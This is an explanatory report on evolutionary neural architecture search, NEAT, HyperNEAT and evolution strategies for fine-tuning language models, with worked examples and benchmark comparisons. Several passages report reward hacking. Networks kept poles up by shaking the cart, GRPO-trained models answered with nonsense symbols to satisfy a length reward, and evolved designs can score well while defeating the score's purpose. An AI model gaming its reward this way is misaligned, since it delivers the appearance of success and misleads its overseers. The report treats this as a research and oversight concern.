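# Searching for neural network designs with evolution and chaos: what works and what it means for safety

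## What does it mean to search for a neural network design?

Neural architecture search is the automated design of neural networks. People specify a set of possible designs and a way of scoring them, and an algorithm then tries some of the designs and returns the best one it has found. The algorithm is often evolutionary, meaning it makes new designs by altering and combining old ones that scored well. In their survey *Neural Architecture Search*, White, Safari and colleagues (2022) trace the idea to the late 1980s. They date wide interest in it to 2017, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published a search that used 800 GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that do most neural network training) for two weeks.

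### Architecture and weights

A neural network is a function that turns numbers into other numbers, for instance the pixels of a photograph into a probability that it shows a cat. It is made up of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed formula, such as "replace anything negative with zero". Neurons are arranged in layers, and the output of one layer usually serves as the input of the next.

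The weights are the numbers by which each neuron multiplies its inputs. The architecture is the network's layout: the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, the operation each layer performs and which layer feeds which. For example, a layer of two neurons with three inputs each has six weights. The architecture determines how many weights there are, but not their values, such as whether the first is 0.4 or −2.

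Training sets the weights. The standard method, gradient descent, uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. For each weight, calculus gives the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The method then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, if a network has one weight, *w*, and its loss is (*w* − 3)², then at *w* = 1 the loss is 4 and the slope is −4. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves up by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, to 1.4, and the loss falls to 2.56. More steps bring *w* arbitrarily close to 3. Large networks do the same with billions of weights at once, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes in one pass.

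The architecture has no gradient to follow, because a network can have five layers or six but not 5.01, and there is no gradual path from one type of layer to another. Risi, Tang, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *The Basics*, a chapter of their textbook *Neuroevolution*, give this as a reason to use evolutionary methods, which need only a score for each design, not a gradient. Other methods get around the problem. For example, White and colleagues describe DARTS, which blends the alternatives during the search to create a gradient, then settles on definite choices at the end. Usually, though, someone fixes the architecture before training begins, and this has mostly been a researcher relying on intuition and repeated experiments. The field jokingly calls this "graduate student descent", a name Risi and colleagues repeat in their chapter *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search*.

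### What the search needs

To take over design work from a graduate student, an algorithm needs a search space, which is the set of all designs it can propose. Each design in the space is called a candidate. People decide what the space includes. White and colleagues point out that a small space of hand-picked components makes it easy to find a decent design but unlikely that the design will be new, while a large space of primitive parts allows novelty but takes much longer to search.

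It also needs an evaluator, the procedure that gives each candidate its score. The score is the candidate's fitness, a word from biology that here means only "the number by which the algorithm decides what to keep". For neural networks the evaluator usually trains the candidate by gradient descent and then measures it on validation data, examples that played no part in setting the weights. So there are two nested searches, which White and colleagues write as a single problem. In slightly simplified notation:

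> find the architecture *a* in the search space that minimises V(ŵ(*a*), *a*), where ŵ(*a*) is the set of weights *w* that minimises T(*w*, *a*)

T is the loss on the training data, and V is the loss on the validation data. The inner search uses gradient descent to find weights. The outer search looks for architectures and is the subject of this report. The inner search uses nearly all the compute, because each candidate architecture needs its own training run before it can be scored.

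Evaluators therefore shorten the training. For example, the system in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) trains each candidate for only 30% of its planned schedule, with a cap of one GPU-hour, and then fully trains the best eight. This assumes that designs that lead early also lead late. Risi and colleagues consider this a good assumption because early and final performance often correlate strongly, but the search may still discard a design that learns slowly and would have ended well.

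Fitness can include more than accuracy. In one experiment that Risi and colleagues describe, the formula is

> *f* = −E √(1 + *rc*)

where E is the network's error, *c* its number of connections and *r* a constant that sets how much size counts. Higher is better, so error and size both hurt. The square root makes the penalty bite hardest on small networks: with *r* = 0.1, going from four connections to five worsens the score by about 3.5% at the same error, and going from 50 to 51 by less than 1%. The designers wanted simple networks and had to say so in arithmetic. Anything they wanted and left out of the formula would have had no influence on the outcome.

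Picking the best of many candidates by validation score selects partly for luck, because some candidates happen to suit those particular examples. A fair estimate of the winner's performance requires a held-out test set, data that played no part in choosing the design. Jeong and colleagues' system selects on validation scores alone and never receives the test results.

### One generation, by hand

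In a tiny example search space, every network has three layers, and each layer can have 2, 4, 8 or 16 neurons, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible designs. 8-4-2 means eight neurons in the first layer, four in the second and two in the third. Fitness is the percentage of validation examples that the network classifies correctly after training. All the scores below are invented.

The algorithm begins with a population of four randomly drawn candidates. It trains and scores each one, keeps the best two as parents, and replaces the other two with their offspring.

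| Design | Where it comes from | Fitness | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-4-4 | random start | 61 | discarded |
| 8-4-2 | random start | 74 | kept as a parent |
| 2-8-8 | random start | 58 | discarded |
| 16-8-4 | random start | 70 | kept as a parent |
| 16-4-2 | crossover: first layer from 16-8-4, the others from 8-4-2 | 69 | joins the population |
| 8-8-2 | mutation of 8-4-2: second layer changed from 4 to 8 | 79 | joins the population |

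Crossover, which combines two parents, produced a network worse than either of them. This happens often and does little harm, because the next round of selection will remove the network. Mutation, which changes one parent, produced the best design so far. After six training runs, the population's average score has risen from 65.75 to 73 and its best score from 74 to 79. In the next generation, 8-8-2 and 8-4-2 become the parents, and the cycle of varying, scoring and selecting repeats until a score is good enough or the money runs out.

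Real versions of this loop differ in how they choose parents, how many candidates they replace at a time and what a mutation may alter. It can also work on weights instead of layouts. In the *Introduction* to their book, Risi and colleagues describe a population of 100 sets of weights for one network, from which the algorithm keeps the best 20 and uses them to breed 80 new ones. The name neuroevolution covers both uses.

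Some searches keep a population of designs because a search that only improves its single best design stops at the first one that no small change can improve, however poor it is. Keeping several candidates in different parts of the space gives some protection against this, although Risi and colleagues warn that in practice the survivors tend to become similar and settle on one such design anyway.

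### Why not try everything?

With only 64 designs, it would be sensible to try them all. But the number of designs grows quickly as layers are added. A network with five layers, each of which can be any of twelve types, has 12⁵ = 248,832 possible designs. If each takes one GPU-hour to try, a single GPU would need about 28 years. A thousand GPUs would finish in about ten days, so a rich company could do it. With ten layers, there are 12¹⁰ designs, or about 62 billion, and the same thousand GPUs would need roughly 7,000 years.

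A space of five layers and twelve types is small by the field's standards. Common ones range from a few thousand designs to more than 10²⁰, according to White and colleagues. NAS-Bench-101, which researchers use as a benchmark because results for its designs are already tabulated, holds 423,624. The DARTS search space holds about 10¹⁸. Jeong and colleagues allow up to 20 slots in a network and up to eight interchangeable parts for each slot, which gives a maximum of about 10¹⁸ combinations. Their evolutionary phase may evaluate 160 of them. When they tried a separate slot for every operation, the count reached about 10⁹⁰ and they abandoned the idea.

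The early searches still used a lot of computation. Two weeks on 800 GPUs is 268,800 GPU-hours, more than the five-layer example would take from start to finish.

A search tests a tiny fraction of the possible designs and returns the best one it finds, which may be much worse than the best in the whole space. Random search draws candidates independently and keeps the best. Evolutionary search instead breeds new candidates from the best ones so far, which improves on random search only if similar designs tend to score alike, because then other good designs are likely to be found near a good one.

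### Random, pseudo-random and chaotic

The loop above relies on chance to choose the starting designs, the parent that mutates, the layer that changes and what it changes to. In this literature, "randomness" refers to three different things, and much of the enthusiasm for "chaos" in search depends on confusing them.

Krister Shalm, a physicist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes true randomness as "something that nothing in the universe can predict in advance". In 2025, NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder opened a public source of it. The apparatus measures pairs of entangled photons 250,000 times a second and distils the results into strings of 512 random bits.

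A pseudo-random number generator uses a formula to compute a long sequence of numbers from a starting number, the seed. The sequence appears random "according to specified statistical tests" (NIST glossary, *pseudorandom number generator*), but the same seed always gives the same sequence. Evolutionary searches ordinarily use such numbers, so anyone with the code and the seed can, in principle, repeat a run mutation for mutation. A different seed produces different mutations and may lead to a different design, better or worse. Jeong and colleagues report their main results from one run per task, with seed 42, and repeat six of their 17 tasks with nine further seeds. The results for those six tasks deserve more trust because readers can see how much luck contributed.

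Chaos, in the mathematical sense, involves no chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008, revised 2024), a chaotic system is deterministic and nonlinear, never settles into a repeating cycle, and depends very sensitively on where it starts. Edward Lorenz found the classic case in a simplified weather model in 1963. Suppose two starting points differ by one part in a billion and the gap doubles at every step. After 30 steps the gap is as large as the starting values themselves, and a forecast from one is useless for predicting the other. The average rate of such separation is called the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value in a system that stays within bounds is the usual sign of chaos. Someone who knew the starting value exactly could still compute the entire future. According to the encyclopedia, the popular belief that chaos refutes determinism comes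 from confusing being determined with being predictable.

A pseudo-random generator and a chaotic formula are both deterministic, so each gives the same output every time it starts from the same state. They differ mainly in purpose. Engineers design a generator to pass tests of randomness, whereas a chaotic formula can produce some values far more often than others. Swapping one for the other in a search replaces one fixed sequence with another that has a different pattern, without adding randomness. If the search improves, the change in pattern must be the reason.

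### What "chaos injection" means

"Searching with chaos" has two technical meanings. In the first, a chaotic map, which is a short formula applied repeatedly to its own output, replaces the usual random number generator that drives a search. In the second, chaotic dynamics disturb the network's weights or the activity of its neurons during training. These are separate proposals, and evidence for one provides little support for the other.

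Chaos engineering is a way to build confidence that a large system will withstand failures, and is unrelated to the search for neural network designs. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes the practice at Netflix, where a program called Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours so that engineers learn to build services that survive the loss. The "chaos" is a figure of speech, since the method assumes that the system normally behaves regularly enough to predict. A review also titled *Chaos Engineering* (Tamburri, 2024) classes the practice as software testing and fault injection, and the shared word "injection" may explain some of the confusion.

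An evolutionary search selects designs only for their fitness, whatever supplies its numbers. One question is whether it finds better designs than experts or blind sampling would for the same money. Another is whether people can oversee what it produces. Nobody chose the parts of an evolved design for a reason they could write down. The design may work in a way its makers cannot explain, or it may score well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, which researchers call reward hacking. Oversight matters more the better these searches work, because more evolved designs will then go into use.

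## How does an evolutionary algorithm build a neural network?

The made-up search in the last section described each network with three numbers, such as 8-4-2, and a mutation changed one of them. Three numbers cannot describe a connection that skips a layer or loops back, and they leave out the weights. A method that evolves networks more freely needs a fuller description, called the genome, that it can still mutate and cross. The encoding is the rule for turning a genome into a network.

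### Writing a network down

A direct encoding lists every neuron and every connection. In the simplest kind, the genome is a square grid with a cell for each pair of neurons, and a 1 in the cell means the two are connected. The number of cells is the square of the number of neurons, so a thousand neurons need a million cells. The grid also has a fixed size, so the researcher must guess the maximum number of neurons in advance and repeat the experiment if the guess was too low. Stanley and Miikkulainen, in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002), point out both problems and instead use a list of connections, which can grow.

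An indirect encoding stores rules for building the network. In Gruau's Cellular Encoding (1993), the genome is a small program of cell divisions that grows a network from a single cell. The same gene can act in many parts of the network, which keeps the genome short.

Crossover is harder to get right than mutation. Suppose a network has three hidden neurons (neurons between the inputs and the outputs) called A, B and C. The order in which the genome lists them doesn't affect what the network computes, so [A, B, C] and [C, B, A] are the same network written in two ways. If an algorithm cuts both genomes after the first neuron and swaps the tails, the offspring are [A, B, A] and [C, B, C]. Each is missing one of the three neurons that both parents had. This is called the competing conventions problem. The number of possible orders grows quickly, from six for three neurons to 3,628,800 for ten.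 Crossover is even harder when the parents have different layouts, because they may have no corresponding parts to swap. Some researchers used mutation alone for this reason.

### NEAT

Stanley and Miikkulainen's method, NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies (NEAT), evolves a network's layout, or "topology", and its weights together, without gradient descent. Every network in the first generation is as small as possible, with inputs connected directly to outputs, random weights and no hidden neurons.

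The genome is a list of connection genes. Each gene records where the connection starts, where it ends, its weight, whether it is switched on, and a serial number called the innovation number. Mutation can do three things:

- It can change weights, usually by nudging them and occasionally by drawing new ones.
- It can add a connection between two neurons that had none.
- It can add a neuron in the middle of an existing connection. NEAT switches the old connection off and adds two new ones. The one leading into the new neuron has a weight of 1, and the one leading out has the old connection's weight, so the network at first behaves almost as it did before.

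Whenever a mutation creates a new gene, NEAT gives it the next number from a counter that the whole population shares. If mutations make the same structural change to two networks in the same generation, both new genes get the same number. Offspring inherit the numbers unchanged. Two genes with the same number therefore represent the same connection, so NEAT can line up two genomes without analysing either network.

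This example works through one crossover by hand, with invented weights. The task is XOR, which means outputting 1 when exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is 1. A network without hidden neurons cannot do this. The first generation has genes 1 to 3, which connect X, Y and a constant input called the bias to the output. A mutation then splits the connection from Y, creating hidden neuron H and genes 4 and 5 for its two connections. Later, one descendant adds a connection from X to H (gene 6), and another adds one from the bias to H (gene 7). These two become parents, and parent A has the higher fitness.

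| Gene | Connection | Parent A | Parent B | Offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X → output | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5, from B |
| 2 | Y → output | −0.4, off | −0.8, off | −0.4, off, from A |
| 3 | bias → output | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2, from A |
| 4 | Y → H | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3, from B |
| 5 | H → output | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.4, from A |
| 6 | X → H | 0.6 | none | 0.6, from A |
| 7 | bias → H | none | 0.3 | none |

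For genes that both parents have, NEAT picks one parent's version at random. Genes that only one parent has come from the fitter parent, so the offspring gets gene 6 and not gene 7. When one parent is fitter, the offspring therefore always has that parent's connections, with weights mixed from both parents. If the parents are equally fit, NEAT chooses the unmatched genes at random too, so the offspring could get both 6 and 7. Crossover in NEAT mostly remixes weights, while new structure comes from mutation.

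### Why new structure needs protection

A new neuron or connection usually lowers a network's fitness at first, because the weights have had no time to adjust. Small networks also adjust faster than large ones. Ordinary selection would therefore remove nearly every new structure within a generation or so, including those that would have improved fitness later.

NEAT protects them by dividing the population into species, within which networks mainly compete. It measures how different two genomes are with the formula

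> δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

D is the number of disjoint genes, which are unmatched genes within the range of the other parent's innovation numbers. E is the number of excess genes, which are unmatched genes beyond that range. W is the average difference between the weights of matching genes. N is the number of genes in the larger genome, but it can be set to 1 when both genomes have fewer than 20 genes. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ set how much each term counts. In most of their experiments, Stanley and Miikkulainen set these constants to 1, 1 and 0.4, and put two networks in different species if δ exceeded 3.

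In the example above, gene 6 is disjoint, gene 7 is excess, and the five matching weights differ by 0.36 on average. With N = 1, δ = 1 + 1 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 2.14, so the parents belong to the same species. One more unmatched gene would raise δ to 3.14 and put them in different species. They would then hardly ever mate, because the rate of mating between species was 0.001.

NEAT then divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species. It assigns offspring to each species in proportion to the sum of these adjusted values, which equals the species' average fitness. Suppose 148 of 150 networks form one species with an average fitness of 9, and two networks with a new layout form another with an average of 6. If offspring were assigned in proportion to unadjusted fitness, the second species would get about one of the next 150 places. Under NEAT's rule, it gets 6/15 of them, or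 60. This lets a good layout survive a poor start, but it also keeps bad layouts alive for a while. NEAT stops a species from reproducing if its best fitness has not improved for 15 generations.

### How well did NEAT work?

NEAT solved XOR in all 100 runs, testing an average of 4,755 networks per run. Its solutions had 2.35 hidden neurons on average, while the smallest possible solution has one.

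The harder test was pole balancing, in which the network pushes a simulated cart left or right to keep two hinged poles, one 1 metre long and the other 10 centimetres, upright for 30 minutes of simulated time. In the easier version, the network receives all positions and velocities, while in the harder version it must work out the velocities from past positions, which requires connections that loop back. The table shows the average number of networks each method tested before it found a solution.

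| Method | What it evolves | With velocities | Without velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary programming | weights | 307,200 | not reported |
| Conventional neuroevolution | weights | 80,000 | not reported |
| SANE | neurons for a fixed layout | 12,600 | not reported |
| Cellular Encoding | layout and weights | not comparable | 840,000 |
| ESP | neurons for a fixed layout | 3,800 | 169,466 |
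| NEAT | layout and weights | 3,600 | 33,184 |

With velocities, the difference between NEAT and ESP is not statistically significant. Without them, NEAT needed about a fifth as many tests as ESP because it got stuck less. ESP had to restart about four times per solution, whereas NEAT never restarted. Stanley and Miikkulainen note that the two progress at similar rates apart from the restarts. NEAT's controllers were not more robust than those of the other methods. They coped with 286 of 625 new starting positions, compared with 289 for ESP and 300 for Cellular Encoding. The comparison covers only neuroevolution methods and uses published results for the methods other than NEAT.

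The harder version also needed a special fitness function. Gruau and colleagues had introduced it because a network could otherwise keep the poles up by shaking the cart rapidly back and forth, without working out any velocities. They put 90% of the weight on a term that penalised this shaking.

Stanley and Miikkulainen removed parts of NEAT one at a time and repeated the easier task to see which parts mattered. They counted a run as failed if it found no solution within 1,000 generations, and they left failed runs out of their averages.

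| Version of NEAT | Networks tested | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3,600 | 0% |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0% |
| Random starting layouts | 23,033 | 5% |
| Random starting layouts, no species | 25,600 | 25% |
| No growth, ten hidden neurons throughout | 30,239 | 80% |

Starting with small networks and growing them made the most difference. Crossover also helped, but less, and NEAT without it still beat every version that started with larger networks. The benefit of species is harder to judge. New structure does not survive without species, so a search that began with minimal networks would stay minimal. The test without species therefore had to start from random layouts, and the fair comparison is with the version that also started from random layouts but kept species. That version tested almost as many networks and failed in one run of 20, compared with five of 20 without species.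 This is weak evidence for species on their own, although growth depends on them.

NEAT can also be combined with gradient descent, as in Backprop NEAT, which David Ha published as a blog post in 2016. Evolution chooses the layout and the formula inside each neuron, and gradient descent sets the weights. For points arranged in concentric circles, Backprop NEAT evolved networks with many sine, square and Gaussian neurons, whereas an engineer would probably have squared the coordinates by hand. *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search* points out that when layouts are compared after training, a powerful one can lose because the chosen training settings don't suit it.

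### Small networks that generate large ones

A direct encoding uses a separate gene for each connection, so it becomes unwieldy for large networks. A pattern that repeats a thousand times also has to evolve a thousand times. HyperNEAT, which Stanley and colleagues developed in the late 2000s, uses NEAT to evolve a small network that generates a large one.

People first place the neurons of the large network at fixed positions, for example on a grid. The small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network, takes the coordinates of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. HyperNEAT runs it once for every possible pair and leaves out connections whose weight is close to zero. It then scores the large network on the task and uses that score as the small network's fitness.

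Suppose the small network computes a bell curve of the distance between the two neurons. Neighbours then get strong connections and distant neurons get none, which is a sensible design for processing images. This one formula sets all 14,641 possible connections between two grids of 11 × 11 neurons. It can also set the about 104 million possible connections between two grids of 101 × 101 neurons without lengthening the genome. If the formula uses the absolute value of a coordinate, the left and right halves of the large network mirror each other.

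Exceptions to a pattern are difficult to evolve with HyperNEAT, because changing one connection in the large network means changing a formula that affects many others. Stanley and Miikkulainen had decided against indirect encodings for NEAT in 2002 partly because such encodings "can bias the search in unpredictable ways". HyperNEAT does have a bias towards regular patterns, which helps when the task has similar regularities.

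### Evolution strategies

NEAT searches layouts and weights together. HyperNEAT does the same for a small network, which then determines the connections and weights of a large one. Backprop NEAT and regularized evolution, a method best known for designing image classifiers, search only layouts. Systems in which a language model writes the mutations also search designs, which they represent as program code. Evolution strategies, at least in the form relevant here, search only the weights of a fixed architecture.

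An evolution strategy keeps a single network. At each step it makes N copies, adds random noise to the weights of each, scores the copies, and moves the original in the direction of the noise that scored well. In the version that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) use in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, the update is

> θ_new = θ + α × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N) / N

Here θ is the list of weights and ε₁ is the first copy's noise, with one number per weight drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. That copy's weights are θ + σε₁, where σ sets the size of the noise. Z₁ is the copy's score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, so it is positive if the copy scored above average and negative if it scored below. The step size is α.

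For example, take a network with two weights, currently (1, 2), and let the score be −(*a* − 3)² − (*b* − 1)², where *a* and *b* are the weights. The best possible weights are (3, 1), but the algorithm sees only scores. The current score is −5. With σ = 0.5 and four copies:

| Noise | Copy's weights | Score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.6) | (1.4, 1.7) | −3.05 | 0.98 |
| (−1.2, 0.4) | (0.4, 2.2) | −8.20 | −1.35 |
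| (0.2, 1.4) | (1.1, 2.7) | −6.50 | −0.58 |
| (0.6, −1.0) | (1.3, 1.5) | −3.14 | 0.94 |

Multiplying each noise vector by its standardised score and averaging gives (0.71, −0.72). With α = 0.5, the weights move to about (1.36, 1.64), and the score rises to −3.1. The second copy scored worst of the four, but it contributed the most to the change in the first weight because its negative standardised score moved the weights in the opposite direction to its noise. The algorithm discards all four copies after the update.

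The true slope at the starting point is (4, −2), so the estimate has the right signs but the wrong proportions. More copies would improve it. For small noise, a copy's score is roughly the original score plus σ times the product of noise and slope. Multiplying each copy's score by its noise and averaging over many copies cancels the original score and leaves σ times the slope. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that in very large networks the expected update approaches the ordinary gradient, provided σ shrinks faster than one over the square root of the number of weights. With larger noise, the update can diverge. An evolution strategy is therefore closer to gradient descent than to breeding, but it needs no calculus. It can work with a score that jumps between right and wrong, and it does not need the memory that backpropagation uses.

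It also runs easily on many machines, because they need to exchange only scores and random seeds. Each machine can use the seeds to rebuild the others' noise.

Researchers took up the method for deep learning in 2017. According to Qiu and colleagues, Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI matched reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely, on control tasks and games, although they needed more samples. Qiu and colleagues put the OpenAI populations at 10,000 copies, while Sarkar and colleagues put the maximum at 1,440. Such and colleagues at Uber trained networks of up to about four million weights with mutation and selection but no crossover. A few million weights looked like the limit, because searching billions by random noise seemed hopelessly inefficient.

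### Evolution strategies on language models

Qiu and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to fine-tune (train further) seven existing language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They changed every weight and used only 30 copies of the model per step. The task was Countdown, in which the model uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. They compared the method with PPO and GRPO, two standard forms of reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model answer each question several times, then uses backpropagation to make the better answers more likely.

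The evolution strategy outperformed PPO and GRPO on all seven models. It raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better GRPO setting. On the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, it reached 14.4% accuracy, while neither PPO nor GRPO exceeded 0.5%.

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) then compared the same evolution strategy code with a different implementation of GRPO. Across two models and four tasks, GRPO did better in seven of eight comparisons. Both papers tested two of the same models, and the table shows those models' accuracy on Countdown. Where there were two GRPO settings, the table shows the better one.

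| Model | Experiment | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 37.6% | 15.2% |

Abdi and colleagues report the peak accuracy during training, which makes both methods look better, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But on the Llama model, the evolution strategy scored about the same in both experiments, while GRPO's score more than doubled. Much of the evolution strategy's original lead therefore probably came from a weak GRPO baseline. Abdi and colleagues describe the methods as within three or four points of each other, which fits their other results but not the 22-point gap on the Llama model. *ESSAM* (2026), which proposes a modified evolution strategy, says the original transfers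 poorly to mainstream maths problems. That seems too harsh in at least one case, because Abdi and colleagues' Qwen model scored 77.4% on the school maths set GSM8K with the evolution strategy and 80.4% with GRPO.

The methods also differ in what they improve. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with an evolution strategy, using the same amount of computation for each, on four models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights. For Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over six tests, single-answer accuracy rose from 44.1% to 47.1% with GRPO and to 45.9% with the evolution strategy. The chance that at least one of 32 answers was right fell from 78.6% to 77.0% with GRPO but rose to 80.4% with the evolution strategy. The other models show a similar trade-off, although the evolution strategy slightly reduced single-answer accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B.

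According to Ba and colleagues, the difference arises because GRPO narrows the model's range of answers, while the evolution strategy learns from copies that behave differently. Diversity helps when one success is enough. Two copies that succeed 90% and 10% of the time will produce at least one right answer in 91% of cases, while two tries from a single model that succeeds half the time will do so in 75%. But training produces a single network, which keeps this advantage only under further conditions. The evolution strategy looks better if something can pick the right answer out of 32 attempts, and GRPO looks better if the user sees only one.

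Researchers disagree about whether the method damages a model's other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and tested it on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Its HellaSwag accuracy dropped by about 10% from its best level and was still falling after Countdown had stopped improving, whereas accuracy with GRPO stayed stable. They blame the size of the changes, since the evolution strategy moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO did. Ba and colleagues also found large changes, 41 to 44 times those of GRPO by their measure, but could cancel most of the small ones with little effect on the target task. These small changes look like accumulated noise in directions that hardly matter. Their models generally kept their abilities on tasks outside the training set, and they suspect that Abdi and colleagues' model overfitted to its 200 training examples. Ba and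 colleagues tested more models and tasks, so the forgetting is probably not inevitable, but they too warn that it may vary by task and build up over repeated training.

A small population may be enough for larger models because they seem to have more improvements near their current weights for random noise to find. On GSM8K, Ba and colleagues found that cutting the number of copies from 64 to 16 lowered the average reward by 0.035 for a 0.5-billion-weight model, but by only 0.003 for a 3-billion-weight model.

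Sarkar and colleagues instead made very large populations practical. A weight matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 normally needs about 16.8 million noise values per copy. Their method, EGGROLL, draws one column and one row of 4,096 values each and multiplies them to fill the matrix, so it needs only 8,192 values. All copies can then share the main calculation, and each adds a correction that takes little computation. For billion-weight models with large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster. This noise is more regular than fully independent noise, but the sum over many copies can still change the matrix in any direction. According to a formula in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), using it instead of independent noise increases the variance of the estimate by only about 0.1% for a matrix of this size.

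Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch, using up to 1,048,576 copies per step. Its weights were 8-bit whole numbers, which require special care to train with backpropagation. The model needed 3.40 bits to predict each byte of text (lower is better), compared with 3.58 for a conventional Transformer trained by plain gradient descent. Because the two networks have different architectures, the result shows that such training is possible but doesn't show that it is the better method. They also describe EGGROLL as competitive with GRPO on an existing model with 1.5 billion weights. Others have worked with larger models. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* covers models of up to 14 billion weights, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) includes training runs on one with 32 billion.

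Because the method needs only a score, it suits goals that are hard to express as an error on one output. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses it to reward agreement between a model's answer to a question and its separate statement about whether it knows the answer. Reinforcement learning can also reward a pair of outputs, so the advantage is mainly over training on fixed examples.

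Qiu and colleagues also claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to give short answers, using a reward that measured only length. Models trained with GRPO sometimes answered with a few nonsensical symbols unless training included a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model. Models trained with the evolution strategy never did this, even without the penalty, in four runs at each of two settings. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the evolution strategy optimises the average score of many slightly different networks, so a trick that works only at one exact set of weights adds little to that average. They had no direct evidence for this, and the experiment covers one model and one simple reward. Averaging also would not prevent a trick that works equally well in every slightly altered copy.

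## Does evolution find better architectures than random search?

Stanley and Miikkulainen compared NEAT only with other evolutionary methods, so their results don't show whether any of these methods beats random search. In a fair comparison, both searches use the same search space, train and score candidates in the same way, and get the same amount of computation. Each search also needs several runs, because a single run may do well by luck. Many published comparisons did not meet these conditions, often because the random search got far less computation than the other search.

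### Searching for a cell

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers that repeat a small building block called a cell. The best-known search space for such classifiers is the NASNet space, which Real, Aggarwal and colleagues used in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018). People fix the outline of the network in advance as three stacks of "normal" cells, separated by "reduction" cells that shrink the image. All normal cells share one layout and all reduction cells share another, so the search has only two cells to design.

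Each cell receives the outputs of the two cells before it, which count as results 0 and 1. The first step picks two of the available results, applies an operation to each and adds them to make result 2. The second step can choose from results 0, 1 and 2, and so on for five steps. The cell then joins any unused results to form its output. The eight operations include several kinds of convolution (sliding a small filter across the image), pooling (replacing each patch with its average or maximum) and leaving the input unchanged.

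The first step has 2 × 2 choices of inputs and 8 × 8 choices of operations, or 256 possibilities. The fifth has 6 × 6 × 64 = 2,304. Multiplying all five steps for both cells gives about 3 × 10²⁹ descriptions, although many of them describe the same network. The search can score cells in a small network that takes little compute to train, and people can then build a larger one by repeating the best-scoring cells more often and widening them.

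### Regularized evolution

Real and colleagues start with a population of 100 random designs, all trained and scored. Their algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Draw 25 members of the population at random.
2. Copy the one with the highest validation accuracy and mutate the copy.
3. Train and score the new design, and add it to the population.
4. Discard the oldest member, however good it is.

The algorithm mutates a design by picking one of its two cells, one of that cell's five steps and one half of that step, then changing either the input or the operation. In 5% of cases, it changes nothing and trains the same design again. It doesn't use crossover. The sample size controls how strongly the search favours good designs. With a sample of one, every member of the population is equally likely to become a parent, so scores don't affect which designs come next.

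The fourth step differs from standard tournament selection, in which the algorithm discards the worst member of the sample and a design with the top score can stay for the whole experiment. This is a problem because training is noisy, so the same architecture can score higher or lower each time.

Suppose a mediocre design gets the highest score in the population by luck. It has a 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%, chance of appearing in a sample of 25, and it becomes the parent whenever it does. If nothing beats its score, the standard version could give it more than 4,000 offspring over 20,000 rounds. When the algorithm discards by age, the design leaves after 100 rounds with about 22 offspring. These are trained from scratch and are unlikely to repeat the luck, so the line soon dies out, while a good architecture's line survives because its descendants keep scoring well.

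Real and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture. In small experiments, discarding by age gave significantly higher accuracy in four of five combinations of dataset and search space. They also built an artificial problem in which the only difficulty was a noisy score. Discarding by age was never worse there, and did better as the problem grew. These results make the explanation plausible but don't prove that the same thing happens with neural networks.

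### Evolution, reinforcement learning and random search at equal cost

Real and colleagues compared their algorithm with random search and with a reinforcement learning method that trains a "controller" network to propose high-scoring designs. Other researchers had designed the NASNet space for that method. All three searches used the same code to build, train and score networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images in ten classes. Each search had five runs of 20,000 designs. A run took 450 GPUs about a week, or nearly four GPU-hours per design. Before these runs, Real and colleagues tried five settings for evolution and eight for reinforcement learning.

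Evolution improved fastest, reaching half of the maximum accuracy in roughly half the time that reinforcement learning took. By 20,000 designs, the two had similar accuracy, but the evolved networks needed less computation to classify an image. Random search ended behind both, and its best networks were less accurate than the evolved ones while needing about as much computation. Real and colleagues show this gap in graphs without giving a number, but their comparison meets the conditions for a fair contest better than most. They acknowledge that random search might produce equally good models if it ran for a very long time.

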